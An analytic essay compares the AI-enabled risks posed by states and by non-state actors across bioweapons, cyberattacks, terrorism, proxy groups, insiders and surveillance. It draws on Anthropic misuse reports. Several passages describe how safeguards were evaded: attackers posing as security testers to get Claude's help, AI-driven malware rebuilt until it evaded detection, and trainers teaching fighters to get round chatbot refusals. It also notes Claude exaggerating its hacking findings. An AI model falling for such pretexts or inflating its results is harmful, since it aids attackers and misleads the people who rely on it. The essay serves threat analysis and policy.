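Three cases involved civilian research with links to a state. In one, a customer of another reseller wanted a grant to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached the non-novel threshold, but Anthropic's filters allowed this work because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

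In another of the three, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and design molecules based on them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered toxins that can paralyse. In the last, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national research programme told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of the substances vague in official progress reports.

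In the remaining case, Anthropic mentioned a credible institution but no government backer. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters restricted all of this work to two of its weakest models. The company judged that they gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

These cases are good evidence that state-backed scientists want the best American models and that resellers will go to some trouble to supply them. The scientists in these cases wanted the models mostly for grant writing, planning, analysis and computer-based design. A competent laboratory can do much of this without AI, but more slowly.

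The cases Anthropic published are poor evidence that any government was trying to build a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the cases before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, which goes well beyond what Anthropic asserts. He also treated it as fact that China is still developing biological weapons, whereas the US State Department says it cannot tell whether China ended its old programme.

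Anthropic points out that scientists may not know what their work is for, as most of those at Biopreparat did not. This is a fair reason not to trust a project just because its staff seem innocent, but it would also cast suspicion on nearly any state laboratory that studies dangerous diseases, including those developing vaccines.

The cases don't show that states misuse AI for biology more than terrorists do, either, because Anthropic chose them as illustrations. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its filters are designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so an amateur might give up after a few refusals and never become a case study. A government that runs its own models would not appear in Anthropic's records.

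### Whether AI narrows the gap

Whether AI narrows the gap between amateurs and states depends on how one measures the gap. The table gives invented chances of meeting each of the five needs, without and with AI, for someone who has already met the needs listed above it. Multiplying the chances in a column gives the chance that a determined attempt works. The trained group is a small team with some money, a laboratory and a few biologists. For the amateur's hands-on skill, the table uses the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated.

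| Need | Amateur | Trained group | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.1 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.98 |
| Hands-on skill | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.9 → 0.95 |
| Materials | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Equipment | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.7 → 0.7 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Delivery | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| All five | 0.002% → 0.045% | 1.3% → 7.9% | 51% → 67% |

AI raises the amateur's chance of success about 22-fold and the state's only 1.3-fold, but that adds about 0.04 percentage points for the amateur and 16 for the state. The gap between them therefore widens in percentage points, even though the state goes from being some 25,000 times as likely to succeed as the amateur to 1,500 times as likely.

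Multiplying the absolute gain by the number of actors willing to attack gives the number of extra attacks that succeed. With these figures, about 375 willing amateurs would add as many successes as one willing government, and three willing trained groups would add slightly more. AI may also raise H, the harm from a successful attack, if a state that can already make known agents uses AI to design new ones that existing drugs do not stop.

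The trained group's chance rises sixfold, or by more than six percentage points, so its gain is large in both relative and absolute terms. The evidence on protein design and the exercise with the microbiologists also suggest that people with a laboratory and general training gain a lot. A small state with a weak weapons programme could be in a similar position. Discussion of amateurs with chatbots may therefore draw attention away from the people AI helps most in practice.

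The table assumes that everyone uses equally good models, which favours private groups. A government can train its own model without filters or obtain one from a national company. Anthropic found that seven Chinese AI developers had covertly collected Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. It warns that models trained this way can provide dangerous biological capabilities without Claude's safeguards. If the developers release these models for download, private groups will get them too.

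Better automation of laboratory work could help amateurs more than better advice would. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that automation will help narrow the gap between a computer design and a working organism. If machines raised the amateur's chance of succeeding at the hands-on work from 0.07 to 0.5, the overall chance of success would rise about sevenfold, to roughly 1 in 300. The main obstacles would then be materials, equipment and delivery. Companies that sell DNA and laboratory services can refuse suspicious customers, but a government can make what it needs itself.

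## Cyberattacks by states, criminals and individuals

AI can do far more of the work in a cyberattack than in a biological attack, because a cyberattack requires no microbes or laboratory. It can write the malicious code, run it against a victim and sort through the stolen data. Governments, criminals and lone individuals have all used AI this way, and fear of punishment has stopped few of them.

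### Why punishment deters few hackers

Deterrence by punishment depends on identifying the attacker, which often takes months after a cyberattack. In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, and the United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December. Hackers can also hide by using stolen AI accounts. Anthropic found several who ran attacks this way, so that the activity seemed to come from the accounts' owners.

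Most cyberattacks, like border raids between nuclear powers, do too little harm to provoke serious retaliation. Futurescot reported that Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described AI algorithms as "weaponised often just below the threshold of traditional warfare".

Criminals whose own government leaves them alone have little to fear unless they travel. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and the police there have mostly tolerated gangs that attack only foreigners. American agents seized Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole payment-card data, in the Maldives in 2014, and a US court sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Russia got him back in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

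Even quick attribution may not deter a state. In late October 2026 hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea within days (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and about $3 billion was soon frozen. The rest equals roughly a tenth of North Korea's annual economic output, by South Korean estimates. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions, so its leaders had little more to lose by being caught.

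In this theft a government behaved like a criminal gang, but unlike most gangs, North Korea spends the money on weapons of mass destruction. It accounts for almost 90% of this year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks. Greig quotes a researcher who says the hackers usually pass stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen.

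The hackers were also patient. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) dates the first breach to June, more than four months before the theft. The case is weaker evidence about AI, because the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic thinks ordinary automation, supervised by people, moved the stolen funds through about 12,000 digital wallets.

### What AI did for five attackers

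Anthropic's reports contain some of the most detailed public cases of AI-assisted hacking, though they cover only people the company caught misusing its model Claude. The first case in the table comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and the others from Anthropic's September 2026 report. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a group it links to Russian state espionage.

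| Attacker | What AI did | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Chinese state group | 80–90% of the hands-on work | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Russian espionage group GTG-20006 | Ran phishing, rebuilt detected malware, sorted stolen data | Over 20 targets; drone technology and 300,000 identity records stolen |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Nearly all the work in one large breach | Data stolen from about 200 organisations in that breach alone |
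| Chinese-speaking group including two students | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | About 50 targets; student and citizen records stolen |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Ran teams of AI agents, helped build a search engine for stolen personal data | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |

The Chinese operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. In one type of task, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its results.

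The spy group GTG-20006 sought military intelligence, mostly about Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and altered the malware until it evaded them. Each new detection used to give defenders time, because spies had to rebuild their tools by hand. The group also spent several days taking apart the vision software of a military drone. That theft could lead to deaths in the war, a harm that counting stolen records would not measure.

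The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money and worked fast. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies it was also extorting.

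The hacktivist broke into a third of the targets, apparently a higher success rate than the Chinese state group's. But the hacktivist had newer models and was attacking political parties, think tanks and media outlets, which are usually easier to breach than government agencies and large technology companies. Anthropic reports no deaths or blackouts in any of the five cases.

### Skill no longer identifies the attacker

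Anthropic concludes from these cases that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. It says campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. State and private attackers now differ mainly in what they want. Both use familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing, which AI has made much cheaper to use on many victims at once.

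A larger study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gives this some support. The researchers analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. They matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

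The score adds the factors because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. An account with working malware but no known victim would then be overlooked. The drawback of adding is that a high score does not mean an attack is likely to succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explains about 8% of the variation. The strongest marker of high risk was using AI to move from computer to computer inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did so scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts.

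The most dangerous user in the study in 2025 was a suspected Chinese state group, which scored 100, the maximum. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. By the summer of 2026, however, anyone could download free software that did much the same.

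Like Anthropic's biology cases, the study misses governments that run their own models. Investigators can still learn something from an attacker's targets and language, which is partly how Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russia. The group that included the students is harder to attribute. It collected American military documents of the kind a spy agency would want, but its members' hands-on break-ins all targeted Chinese victims. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a government behind it.

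### The warnings of late 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access (Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

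The FBI warned on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's required term for AI.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests.

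These warnings are good evidence that attacks are increasing, but they barely help in comparing states with private groups. A British figure is more useful. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. The figure does not separate spying from preparation for sabotage, and it covers only incidents that the NCSC managed.

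In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, AI mainly makes attacks more frequent and more likely to succeed, and the worst outcomes still depend on who wants to cause them.

### What would make a cyberattack catastrophic

A catastrophic cyberattack would have to disable an essential service across a wide area for longer than people could manage without it. No attack has come close to doing this. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. To keep a country without power for weeks, attackers would need to damage equipment that is slow to replace, or strike again faster than engineers could make repairs.

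Water systems are usually local, so an attacker would have to disable many of them separately. Finance is more concentrated, but it can often recover from backups and reserves. Binance, for example, closed for several days and used its reserves to replace the coins stolen from it. An attack that corrupted the records of several major banks along with their backups would be much worse, because nobody could be sure who owned what.

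States have the strongest combination of access and patience. In February 2024 the NCSC co-signed an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into American infrastructure, including energy and water systems. The agencies found that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its targets had little value for spying, and American officials concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

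A government has good reason to save such access for a war, because using it reveals it. The threat of retaliation also deters less once the two sides are fighting. A state's restraint in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that it would never use its access.

AI could make this preparation more dependable. Suppose a government needs hidden access to 20 power facilities on the day a war begins, and each foothold has an independent 90% chance of surviving until then. The chance of still having all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI agents like those of GTG-20006 raised each foothold's chance to 98%, the chance of keeping all 20 would be about 67%. In practice, defenders who found one foothold would search for others, so the gain might be smaller.

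Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's computers and demand payment, have nearly the opposite incentives. They need victims who can still pay and governments that do not pursue them too aggressively. In May 2021 an attack by the DarkSide gang led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. DarkSide then announced that it wanted to make money, not create "problems for society", and within about a week said it was closing down.

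Criminals can still do serious harm without intending to. The NCSC cites the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed thousands of appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. A gang that attacked a supplier used by hundreds of hospitals could kill many more people.

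A terrorist group or embittered individual might want to cause a blackout for its own sake. Such people have rarely had the skill, but the hacktivist's campaign suggests that AI is making it easier for them to attack ordinary websites, at least. Industrial equipment is harder to attack because the attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the network. But criminals sell access to the networks they break into, so a destructive group might be able to buy that access. At one energy company, the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. An extortionist would mainly use this as a threat, but someone who wanted to destabilise a local grid might try switching thousands of chargers at once.

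For now, a deliberate, lasting power or water outage is most likely to come from a state at war. As AI improves, the risk from private attackers who want to cause one may grow the most, because they mainly lack skill.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation by early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which is consistent with the experts' observation because those attacks used old weaknesses. The NCSC added that good security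 practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Today's attack software is also noisy, which makes it easy to detect. Detection matters less to criminals who plan to finish within hours than to governments that want to stay hidden for years. The NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

A repair protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a hospital installs each repair 20 days after its release. The hospital is safe if attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, but if AI cuts that time to two days, it is exposed for 18 days every time. *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, in The Record, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Some industrial equipment is so old that its makers no longer issue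 repairs.

The strongest models have improved quickly too. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw. Who gets such models first will affect the balance. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, which have tighter safeguards. One criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days failed to gain access to an unreleased version of Claude.

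David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to work alone. That seems right for hospitals, water companies and other organisations with old equipment and few security staff. Large software companies may already be better off, because they can use the best models to search their own code for flaws and repair it themselves. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in ageing infrastructure on a large scale.

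## Armed groups, state proxies and insiders

Terrorist groups already use AI, but in the best-documented case they used it to fight better with guns and bombs. Other dangerous actors are hard to classify as state or non-state. They include rebels armed by a government, freelancers who may be working for an army, and a scientist believed to have taken anthrax from a government laboratory.

### Boko Haram's AI units

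Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria with two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the death toll of its war at about 43,000. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members, who told her that both factions had set up specialist AI units of five to 20 people.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes how the units worked. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They passed questions to a commander or the unit, whose members entered them into ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or another chatbot and sent back the answers. Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, trained selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers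 also supplied laptops and taught ways to get around the chatbots' refusals.

Former members said AI had helped them repair captured weapons, make stronger explosives and work out why attacks had failed. One recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had since learned from using AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could get over the trenches around army bases, and that 18 died in training and eight made the jump.

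Juelich found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said it had considered mass-casualty weapons. She interviewed mid-level commanders and technical specialists who, according to the magazine ADF, were last involved in 2024. People at that level might not have known about a secret weapons programme, so the interviews can't rule one out.

The study did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. It also relied on what people remembered a year or more later. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved considerably since 2024. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a more recent test by the US Government Accountability Office, which reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist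 attacks when its investigators asked for them.

### Why sceptics expect modest change

Sceptics of AI-enabled terrorism argue that terrorists choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. A failed experiment can waste scarce money and expose a whole network to the police. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA timed many of its bombs with a small Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking meters would run out.

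In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian note that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. They expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with much of it in propaganda and recruitment, and they expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent. One of their examples is a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators reportedly say the main suspect learned about making explosive devices from YouTube and ChatGPT. Broekaert and Clarke similarly object to the assumption that any destructive tactic a new technology makes possible must transform terrorism.

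The Boko Haram study mostly supports the sceptics' view of what terrorists want from AI, because the group used a chatbot subscription, which is cheap and easy to get, to improve methods it already had. But the study is evidence against the idea that terrorists adopt AI slowly or use it mainly for propaganda. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich says the group's adoption was "faster, more extensive, and more systematic" than she had expected.

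The preference for simple weapons could weaken if AI made biological weapons as easy to use. Byman and Subrahmanian doubt this will happen soon, because most groups would still need a good deal of expertise, money and support.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points to another restraint, the need for local support. Boko Haram has massacred many people in its home region, so this restraint can be weak. The paper also argues that wars between smaller powers and armed groups produce more fighters with operational experience and let skills spread beyond the conflict zone. The Islamic State's AI lessons in Nigeria are an example of skills spreading between groups.

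### Six weapons projects

Anthropic has described six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

| Origin | Work done with Claude | Anthropic's view of who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Specification and sales proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer |
| China | Software for jamming and targeting air defences | A researcher linked to military institutions |
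| China | Intelligence reports on foreign directed-energy weapons | The leader of a three-person team using state-grade methods |
| Russia | Buying foreign goods with military uses through intermediaries | A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Probably freelancers |
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A cell in the north of the country |

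The first four projects were meant for a government or its defence industry, or came from people close to one. The last two are harder to classify. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each kind of user is.

The Yemen cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's filters blocked many of their requests, but not all.

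The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

Anthropic does not say which organisation the cell belonged to. SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen. *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (Harisi, 2026) attributes the work to rebels, while Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) refers only to "a group in Yemen". A Houthi link is likely, because testing rockets in Houthi territory would be hard without the movement's permission. But this does not show that Houthi leaders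 ordered the work, or that Iran knew about it.

The Russian drone team designed software that would let a group of small drones share information, choose targets and fly into them. The targets could include people, and the drones could detonate without a human decision. The team trained its image-recognition system on footage of fighting in Ukraine, used a point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target, and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

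Anthropic thinks the team was a small group of freelancers, not part of the Russian state. Eight of the nine accounts it identified did only ordinary freelance work. But the members had ties to a regional university and claimed to have received money from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology programmes. Anthropic could not verify those claims. If they are true, the team was a proxy, or a state actor if it was working under orders. Otherwise, its members were private weapons designers, perhaps hoping to find a buyer.

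In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that fear of hitting the wrong target will restrain states more than terrorists from using autonomous weapons. Fishman discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. His argument is plausible for an army that has precise alternatives and cares about its public image. But if the defence ministry did fund the Russian team, it was paying for a weapon that could kill people without a human decision.

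### Reaching a proxy through its sponsor

An enemy that cannot deter a proxy group may be able to deter the government that arms it, because that government has cities, an economy and an army to lose. The government can then withhold its most destructive weapons from the group, or threaten to cut off supplies if the group goes too far.

Turkey used this approach in 1998. It massed troops near the Syrian border and demanded that Syria stop sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of a Kurdish militant group fighting the Turkish state. Syria expelled him that October, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya four months later.

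Fear of retaliation may also explain why no government is confirmed to have given a proxy a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon to use against another country. Syria armed Hezbollah for years while holding a large stock of nerve agents. Syria may also have worried about losing control of the nerve agents if it shared them.

To punish a sponsor, a victim has to identify the group that attacked and then connect it to the government behind it. Write a₁ for the chance of identifying the group and a₂ for the chance of making the connection. The sponsor holds back when

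p × B < a₁ × a₂ × r × C

where B is now the gain to the sponsor and C is the cost to it of retaliation.

Identifying the sponsor is not enough to deter it if r, the probability of retaliation, is low. In 2008 gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai. India accused Pakistan's intelligence service of involvement but did not attack, partly because Pakistan has nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir in April 2025, India bombed targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days. A sponsor that had relied on India's earlier caution would have underestimated r.

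A proxy may also have aims of its own. The Houthis rule Yemen's capital and most of its people, so they can be punished directly, unlike a small terrorist cell. In May 2025, after seven weeks of American air strikes, they agreed to stop attacking American ships, but they kept firing missiles at Israel. This year they have attacked Saudi shipping, and Fortune (2026) reports that in August they hit a tanker about 1,000 kilometres from their territory. Adam Baron, a Yemen specialist at New America, told the magazine that they would accept "shorter term pain" for gains such as a longer reach along the Red Sea coast. Iran may welcome such gains, but the Houthis want them for themselves, so threatening Iran would probably not be enough to stop the attacks.

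AI could weaken a sponsor's control further. A group that depends on Iran for missile guidance has to give some weight to Iran's wishes. If the group's own engineers can design the guidance with AI, Iran has less to withhold, and Iran's enemies gain less by pressuring Iran. The Yemen cell had not reached that point when Anthropic found it, and it would still have needed engines, explosives and other parts.

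### Whether a model can be traced like a bomb

In "Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists" (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press asked whether a government could use terrorists to carry out an anonymous nuclear attack. They examined a decade of terrorist incidents and found that when an attack killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally, the perpetrators were identified 97% of the time.

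Lieber and Press argued that once a group was identified, its nuclear supplier would be fairly easy to identify too, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. At the time, Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They concluded that a government that understood this would be as reluctant to give terrorists a bomb as to use one itself.

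Their finding about groups should apply to most attacks planned with AI, because the attackers still have to buy things, travel and talk to one another. A disease that looks like a natural outbreak would be an important exception. Their argument about suppliers applies much less well to AI models. A nuclear bomb contains material that few countries can make, and a sponsor that gives one away has one fewer. A sponsor can copy a model and keep the original, and if the model is open-weight, thousands of other people may have the same files. A sponsor could also just pay for subscriptions and training, as the Islamic State did for its Nigerian affiliate.

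Suppose a sponsor would gain 10 from a successful attack and lose 100 from retaliation, r is 0.8, and a₁ is 0.97. If investigators have a 90% chance of tracing a bomb to the sponsor, the expected loss is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or about 70, and the sponsor keeps the bomb. If they have a 10% chance of tracing a model, the expected loss is about 7.8, and the sponsor hands the model over.

That comparison assumes the attack is certain to succeed with either one. A model provides only advice and software, so the group may well fail. If the group's chance of success were 50%, the sponsor's expected gain would fall to 5, and even the small risk of being traced would deter the sponsor. The sponsor would also have to consider that it could never get the model back. The group could use the model for years, pass it on, or turn it against the sponsor.

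The rarer a model is, the more investigators can learn from it about who supplied it. If they found an unreleased model on a terrorist's computer, and only two or three laboratories had ever owned it, they would have a short list of suspects. The government concerned could still claim that the files had been stolen. Investigators would learn almost nothing about a sponsor from an open-weight model, but the group could have downloaded it without one. A sponsor is therefore most likely to escape blame by supplying an unreleased model that many companies and agencies hold.

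The most valuable things a government could give a proxy for a biological attack are still a dangerous microbe, a laboratory and trained people. These leave more evidence than a copied file does, so Lieber and Press's reasoning applies more strongly to them.

### The anthrax letters

Investigators used the bacteria in the anthrax letters of 2001 to trace the attack to its apparent source, but it took them almost seven years. Someone posted the letters in New Jersey in September and October to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The notes inside praised Allah and condemned America and Israel, and some officials and commentators suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq.

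The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army researcher at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It had first spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked there, and the government agreed to pay Hatfill $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit. Meanwhile, geneticists found unusual mutations in the anthrax from the letters. The FBI compared this anthrax with more than 1,000 laboratory samples and traced it to a flask in Ivins's care.

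Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The rest of the FBI's case was circumstantial, including Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory just before the letters were posted.

If the FBI was right, Ivins used the resources of a government laboratory to carry out an attack that was against the government's own interests. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, and its leaders had every reason not to release anthrax on their own country. Ivins got the strain, the equipment and more than 20 years of practice through his job at the laboratory. That job was to defend against biological weapons, but the same materials and skills could be used in an attack, which is the danger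 of dual-use research. Threatening the US government with retaliation could not have deterred him, because he was not acting for it.

He does not seem to have wanted mass death. The first letters told the recipients to take penicillin, and the FBI thought he may have hoped to revive interest in a troubled anthrax vaccine programme. This fits Amodei's view that the same person seldom has both skill and a wish to kill on a huge scale.

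A rough estimate suggests that such insiders are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose an average of 10,000 Americans worked with dangerous pathogens each year over a 30-year period that included the letters. One attack in that period would be a rate of one per 300,000 person-years, about four times the rate estimated earlier for airline pilots. With only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 54,000 to one per 12 million person-years.

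AI would help such a person mainly with fields outside their own. A microbiologist might know little about delivery, for example, and would otherwise have to read widely or ask a colleague. Needing other people is a safeguard, because any of them might refuse and tell the police. If a plot needs five accomplices and each has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that all five join is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If AI does the work of four of them, the chance of recruiting the remaining one is 70%. The Yemen cell has already used AI to replace engineers who might have refused or talked.

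An insider at an AI company who copied an unreleased model, or used it without its filters, would have access to AI that few governments could match. But unlike Ivins, the insider would not have a laboratory, so a cyberattack or the sale of the model would probably be a more immediate danger than a biological attack.

### Networks across the divide

Cases like these fit Qi Haotian's argument, in the Brookings collection, that the line between states and non-state groups is misleading. He thinks a powerful tool becomes most dangerous when several weaknesses coincide. AI-assisted biological design, for example, poses the greatest risk when laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. He therefore thinks agreements between governments are not enough, and that companies, research institutions and international bodies must also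 be involved. He takes public health as a model, because laboratories, governments and private organisations share warnings about outbreaks.

The history of nuclear weapons supports him. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a private Dutch company that helped develop uranium centrifuges. He took the designs home and used them to help Pakistan make material for a bomb. His smuggling network later sold centrifuge technology to the governments of Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted without its permission and pardoned him in 2004, though many outsiders doubt that he could have done so much without official help.

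Qi's argument is more convincing about capability than about restraint. A ministry, a gang and a lone attacker may all have access to the same model, but they do not have the same things to lose. Whether a threat of punishment would deter them therefore still needs to be considered separately for governments and non-state groups.

Investigators who uncover a network may still be unable to find every copy of the designs it held. In Khan's case, investigators found digital designs for a compact nuclear warhead on his associates' computers but could not establish who else had the files. The United States could press Pakistan over Khan's sales, but it could not threaten any unidentified holders of the files.

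## Government misuse that foreign deterrence does not reach

The strongest reason to think governments are the greater danger is that the threat of foreign retaliation does little to protect a government's own citizens, and fails even between armed states when leaders misjudge what they would lose by attacking. AI could make repression easier, help a few people take over a country, and make war between powerful states more likely.

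In the deterrence condition (p × B < a × r × C), repression differs from a foreign attack mainly in r, the chance of retaliation. Suppose rulers value crushing their opponents at 10 (B) and are sure they can do it (p = 1). Everyone knows who is responsible (a = 1), but the rulers see only a 2% chance of foreign punishment (r = 0.02), which would mean a loss of 100 (C). Their expected gain of 10 exceeds their expected loss of 2, so they go ahead.

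### Surveillance with a small staff

A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform, called Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. An AI model writes an intelligence file on any phone number an officer enters.

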